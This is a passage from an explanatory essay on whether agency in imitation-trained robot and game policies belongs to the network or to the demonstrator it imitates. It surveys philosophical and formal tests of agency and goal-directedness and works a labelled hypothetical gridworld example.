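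VPT became a specialist, trained with one reward, no prompt and a penalty that faded over time. The Minecraft players mattered mainly as a source of skills for RL to find and reward, and the finished policy had no way to select among them. Liu and colleagues' VLA was also a specialist, but it still took instructions about which object to move and where to put it.

π*0.6 has the best claim to be a simulator with changed weights. It still learns by predicting recorded actions, and it keeps poor behaviour in the same network as good behaviour, separated by a label. The label "positive" doesn't select any one demonstrator, however. It selects the robot's own faster and cleaner movements, together with whatever people did when they took over. All the main results also come from specialists prompted for good behaviour. If asking for "negative" reliably produced the slow and clumsy attempts, that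 would be stronger evidence that the network still simulates both.

A specialist can also become one more demonstrator in a new mixture, as the π*0.6 specialists did in the training data for π0.7.

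## Does agency belong to the network or to the demonstrator it imitates?

When a robot running π*0.6 folds a shirt, its movements come from a network that learned them from people and earlier policies. A user supplies the instruction and the "positive" label. Any of these might be the agent, meaning whichever has the aims that the folding serves. Researchers have never agreed on a definition of agency that would settle the matter. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) cites a distinction that the computer scientists Wooldridge and Jennings drew in 1995 between a weak and a stronger notion. An agent in the weak sense acts autonomously, interacts with other agents, responds to its surroundings and takes the initiative. The stronger sense adds humanlike properties such as belief and intention. The robot clearly responds to its surroundings, but whether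 it meets any of the other criteria is debatable.

### Five candidates

In janus's view, the agent is the simulated demonstrator, and the network is more like a law of physics. The same network can simulate a character's plan, an enemy's plan, or an accident that ruins both. In control, a single traffic model can move 128 road users at once, including two drivers competing for the same gap, and it would be odd to attribute both drivers' conflicting goals to the network.

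The comparison with physics has limits. A network predicts well only near its training data, and some vision-language-action models (VLAs) carry out a familiar task regardless of the instruction. One commenter on janus's essay preferred to say that GPT "currently produces simulations". The commenter thought that calling it a simulator suggests too strongly that people know what happens inside it and that it will always behave like one.

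A rival view treats the network as an agent that plays roles. Janus attributes this view to the writer Gwern, who said that people who use GPT for long enough come to think of it as an agent that cares only about roleplaying. Janus compares this to treating physics as an agent that cares only about obeying the laws of physics. An agent that valued accurate prediction would benefit from more predictable input, so Janus proposes testing whether the network acts to make its input easier to predict. Janus had noticed no evidence of such an agent in GPT. After talking to Gwern, Janus added that Gwern's view was subtler and closer to seeing physics itself as an agent that minimises a quantity called free energy. On that view, a good model of the world might have to learn some of the optimisation methods that agents use.

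Janus's test could work for a control policy. Suppose demonstrators turn left half the time and right half the time. The left turn leads to a bare corridor that everyone walks straight down, and the right turn leads to a workshop where people do many different things. An accurate simulator also turns left half the time, but a role-player that valued accurate predictions would turn left more often, because what happens next is easier to predict in the corridor.

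Evidence that a network acts to make its own predictions easier would need careful checking. The earliest versions of VPT, the Minecraft policy, mostly stood idle, and idleness is easy to predict. But the players in the videos were often idle too, and a policy that sees its own idle frames may predict more of them. Removing idle frames from the data led to an active policy, whereas a network that was playing a role and seeking easy predictions could have settled into some other monotonous routine.

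The test also can't detect a role-player that cares only about getting the next action right. Such a role-player would have no reason to choose the corridor, so it would behave exactly like a simulator.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested a different division in a 2020 essay for *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*. He wrote that GPT-3 doesn't look much like an agent and is "more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents", as quoted in Princeton CITP's *GPT-3 Raises Complex Questions for Philosophy and Policy*. He also suggested that GPT-3 might be an engine driving many agents, in which case people should perhaps assess the systems it drives for agency. This differs slightly from janus's view, because a simulated demonstrator is a pattern of behaviour, while a system driven by an engine also includes the machinery that produces the pattern.

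For a robot, that machinery includes cameras, motors and a program that keeps sending new images to the network. The agent could then be the whole loop of network, prompt, body and surroundings. This idea fits Alex Flint's 2020 definition of an optimising system as a part of the universe that moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations. A room with a robot, a prompt and a crumpled shirt meets that definition if the shirt reliably ends up folded.

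*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects that Flint's definition doesn't show which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint adds that someone can redirect an optimising system towards a different target, but the paper points out that changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up. In the robot's case, a new prompt and a jammed motor both change the outcome.

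Agency may also depend on who starts the loop. In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a critic discusses the idea that general intelligence requires agency and autonomy, which would rule out language models. The critic quotes a reply conceding that these models don't form independent goals and that even coding agents usually act only when a user triggers a task. A robot that waits for instructions is in the same position, so if agency requires initiative, the loop has to include the user.

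For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whether a system counts as an agent depends on which description best predicts its behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents his distinction between two ways of explaining a system. The physical stance predicts its behaviour from how it is built and the laws of physics. The intentional stance treats it "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. Newton's laws predict a falling stone better than a desire to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of it than a list of its weights.

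On this approach, we don't have to choose between the network and the simulated demonstrator. "It wants to fold the shirt" may best describe one run, while "it predicts recorded actions" may best describe the network across all its prompts.

A common objection is that the same behaviour can have very different causes. In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible answer to every question a judge might ask and looks up the one it needs. Most philosophers deny that this machine is intelligent, however good its answers are. π0.5 can seem to want an object until someone moves the object and the gripper closes on air, which suggests that it is replaying a stored movement.

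Holbo (2023), in *Do As Do Does, Part Deux*, accepts that anyone who can mimic a chess master is a chess master, but finds it less clear what such behaviour predicts about later behaviour. This matters for control policies, which often encounter situations that no demonstrator faced. Researchers have turned some of these ideas into formal tests that can be applied to an imitator.

### Agents and devices

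Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's two stances into competing predictions of what a system does. A device description is a table that gives an action for each situation. An agent description names a goal and allows some mistakes. Many descriptions of each kind are possible, so they average the probabilities that these descriptions give to the observed actions. Write M_g for the agents' average and M_d for the devices' average. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

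$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

In a test on a small grid with four coloured balloons, the path of a triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was about 940 times as probable under the agent descriptions as under the device descriptions. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, also counted as an agent, because few aimless routes would reach that balloon. A triangle that ran in circles or turned at every wall counted as a device.

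Another triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then changed course for the green one. The device description explained this path better when each agent had one fixed goal, but the agent description explained it much better when agents could occasionally change goals. An unprompted imitator that begins like one demonstrator and continues like another could produce a similar path, and if goal changes are allowed, it would count as a single agent that changed goals.

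The method uses only what the system actually did. Kenton and colleagues object that it could therefore misclassify a lucky accident as agency, such as a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They also note that a system with very few possible actions is already easy to describe, so adding a goal can't simplify the description much.

### Acting differently when actions have different consequences

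Kenton and colleagues instead define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow if someone widened the pipe.

In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

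$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

With p = 0.75 and q = 0.9, this is 70%, compared with 30% for going left. If someone changes q to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that learns of the change should go left. The same happens if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

A further experiment tests what the mouse values by delivering the cheese regardless of where the mouse stands. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it valued its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

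This definition often places agency outside the finished machine. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

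The number of agents can depend on how finely researchers divide the system. For example, in a common RL design, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how good they are. A detailed diagram with two agents and a coarser one with a single agent both describe this design accurately. The procedure for identifying agents also merges agents that share a goal, so two demonstrators who both sought the ball would count as one.

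*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) links causal influence diagrams to Dennett's stances. An ordinary causal graph can represent the physical stance, while a diagram that marks some variables as decisions and others as utilities can represent the intentional stance. Someone has to choose the variables before drawing either kind of diagram.

### A measure of goal-directedness

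*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number. It measures how much better assuming that a system pursues a particular goal predicts its actions than random guessing does.

A goal alone doesn't predict exact behaviour, because agents differ in competence. For each level of success, they therefore take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. For a single choice among n actions, with U measuring how well the outcome meets the goal,

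$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid o) \propto e^{\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid a,\, o]}, \qquad \mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\lambda(a \mid o) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here λ sets the competence, and MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

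The score measures evidence of a goal, so it falls when the goal is easy to achieve. On a windy grid beside a cliff, the best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8. When reaching any of three squares counted as success, the best policy scored 16.8, because more policies would succeed by chance.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative λ predicts its choices perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that researchers could give such scores a minus sign. The measure also can't always distinguish a final goal from a step towards it. If the mouse influences the cheese only through its position, it scores at least as high for reaching that position as for getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues' experiment, which cuts the link between position and cheese, can distinguish the two goals.

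Researchers test whether a system pursues a goal defined over variables they choose, such as which object it reaches. This choice matters most for a policy that takes prompts. MacDermott and colleagues note that researchers have to include the instruction among the variables, or they may miss the goal-directedness of a system that pursues whatever the instruction names. But if they include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some goal always fits exactly what it did. For a robot handling a shirt, the shirt's final position therefore makes more sense as a variable than the angles of the robot's joints.

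### One imitator, a ball and a key

Bloom wrote in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* that it was unclear how to measure an AI's goals, and suggested starting with simulators of gridworld agents whose goals are well understood. The example below follows that suggestion, but it is hypothetical and its numbers are invented.

An agent stands in the middle of a row of eleven squares. A ball lies one to five squares away on one side, and a key lies equally far away on the other, which makes ten possible layouts. The agent picks a side and walks to the object there, then a new round begins. Two demonstrators supply equal amounts of data. One goes to the ball 90% of the time, and its recordings are labeled with the prompt "ball". The other goes to the key 90% of the time, and its recordings are labeled "key". An ideal imitator learns from these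 recordings and acts at temperature 1.

Consider a run of 20 rounds in which every layout appears twice. With the "ball" prompt, the imitator typically reaches the ball 18 times. Suppose its two misses occur in different layouts. The device description is a table with ten entries that it has to learn as the run goes on. It gives each layout's first choice a probability of 1/2, then gives a repeated choice 2/3 and a changed choice 1/3. The probability of the whole run is therefore

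$$M_d = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3}\right)^8 \left(\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{236{,}196}$$

The agent description has only two unknowns, whether the goal is the ball or the key and how often the agent errs. If every error rate up to one half is equally likely beforehand, the run has a probability of 1/3,990 under this description. The probability that the imitator is an agent is then about 98%.

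This figure depends on which devices are allowed. A table that records only which side the ball is on needs two entries instead of ten. If the imitator misses once on each side, the probability of an agent falls to 75%. As with the thermostat, "go to the side with the ball" is nearly as simple as "reach the ball".

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a policy that goes to the ball 90% of the time scores 0.37 per choice with the ball as the goal. Given the "key" prompt, it goes to the key 90% of the time and gets the same score with the key as the goal.

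To apply Kenton and colleagues' test, suppose someone reverses the room, so that choosing left takes the agent to the object on the right. A ball-seeker that knew about the change would start choosing the key's side to reach the ball. The frozen imitator would keep choosing the ball's side 90% of the time, because that is what the recordings show, and would usually end up at the key. It therefore fails the test with either prompt.

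Without a prompt, an imitator with no memory chooses at random each time, picking the ball half the time. One that remembers earlier steps in the run soon settles on one demonstrator's habits, so it mostly seeks the ball in half the runs and the key in the other half.

Suppose RL fine-tuning gives the policy a reward of 1 for reaching the ball, whatever the prompt, and the KL penalty is weak. The policy then reaches the ball almost every time.

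| Frozen policy | How often it reaches the ball | Probability of being an agent | Goal-directedness per choice (maximum 0.69) | Adapts to a reversed room? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator with "ball" prompt | 90% | 98% | 0.37 | No |
| Imitator with "key" prompt | 10% | 98% | 0.37 | No |
| Imitator with no prompt or memory | 50% | About 35% in a typical run | 0 | No |
| Imitator with memory but no prompt | About 90% in half the runs, 10% in the rest | About 98% in a typical run | 0 over all runs | No |
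| Imitator after RL, any prompt | Nearly 100% | More than 99.9% | 0.69 | No |

### Why the answers differ

Every policy fails in the last column because it is frozen and learned nothing that covers a reversed room. The other two methods measure only how well a goal fits the behaviour, so they can attribute a goal to a policy that would never change its choices to reach it. In the reversed room, Orseau and colleagues' method would give the same 98% probability that the imitator with the "ball" prompt is seeking the key. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the imitator would still score 0.37 for the ball, because avoiding the ball counts as much as seeking it. With their optional minus sign, the score would be −0.37, which would reveal the failure.

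Retraining shows where the adaptation comes from. If the original demonstrators know about the reversal and make new recordings, a network trained on those will choose the correct side. If engineers retrain the network on the old recordings, its choice does not change, because the imitation loss only compares predictions with recorded actions. By Kenton and colleagues' criterion, the demonstrators are agents and imitation training alone is not. If the demonstrators are frozen networks, as many of Gato's were, the adaptation must come from the process that trained them.

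RL fine-tuning needs no new recordings. If the room is reversed during training, choices that reach the ball still earn the reward, so the policy learns to choose the other side. The training process is therefore an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense, even though the frozen policy it produces is not. A KL penalty limits this adaptation by keeping the policy close to its old choices. With β at 0.5, a policy trained in the reversed room reaches the ball only 45% of the time when prompted with "ball".

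The two methods disagree about the unprompted imitator with memory for another reason. Orseau and colleagues' method can judge each run separately, so it can find a ball-seeker in one run and a key-seeker in the next. MacDermott and colleagues' score averages over all runs, and no fixed preference between ball and key predicts the imitator's choices across them better than chance. The score rises to 0.33 per choice if researchers allow goals defined over the whole run, such as reaching the same object every time. But neither demonstrator had a preference for consistency, which appears only because the imitator settles on one demonstrator in each run.

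Comparing goal-directedness with and without the prompt comes closest to deciding between the network and the simulated demonstrator. If researchers pool equal numbers of runs with the two prompts, the imitator scores 0 when they consider only which object it reaches, but 0.37 for reaching whatever the prompt names when they also include the prompt. No fixed object explains its behaviour, which fits janus's view that the goal belongs to the simulated demonstrator, but fits just as well with a network that has one standing goal, to do what the prompt says.

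After RL trains the policy to reach the ball, it scores 0.69 even if researchers ignore the prompt, so the goal now seems to belong to the network. But if RL had rewarded the policy for reaching the object named in the prompt, researchers would still have to include the prompt to find any goal.

The change is gradual for only some prompts. In the ordinary room with β at 0.5, RL for the ball makes the policy reach it 98.5% of the time with the "ball" prompt but 45% with the "key" prompt, so its score with the "key" prompt falls from 0.37 to 0.005. With that prompt, the reward and the imitated preference almost cancel out, and the policy looks aimless. At β = 0.1 the reward outweighs the preference, and the policy goes to the ball more than 99.9% of the time even with the "key" prompt.

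A high score without the prompt is still weak evidence of a goal, because a VLA that reaches for the same bottle whatever the instruction would score highly even if it had only memorised a movement. Moving the bottle can expose a memorised movement, but a policy that has learned to reach for moved bottles would pass that test. Researchers could then swap the robot's left and right motor commands, which changes what its actions do but not what it should achieve.

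A frozen network could pass Kenton and colleagues' test if its demonstrators had shown it how. Suppose some of the recorded runs took place in reversed rooms, and the demonstrators discovered this only when their first choice led to the wrong object. From the second round on, they corrected for it. An imitator with memory would learn from these runs to make the same correction while its weights stayed fixed. It would adjust its choices to reach whichever object the prompt named, such as "ball" or "key". Without memory it couldn't tell that the room was reversed, so the network, prompt and memory pass the test only together.
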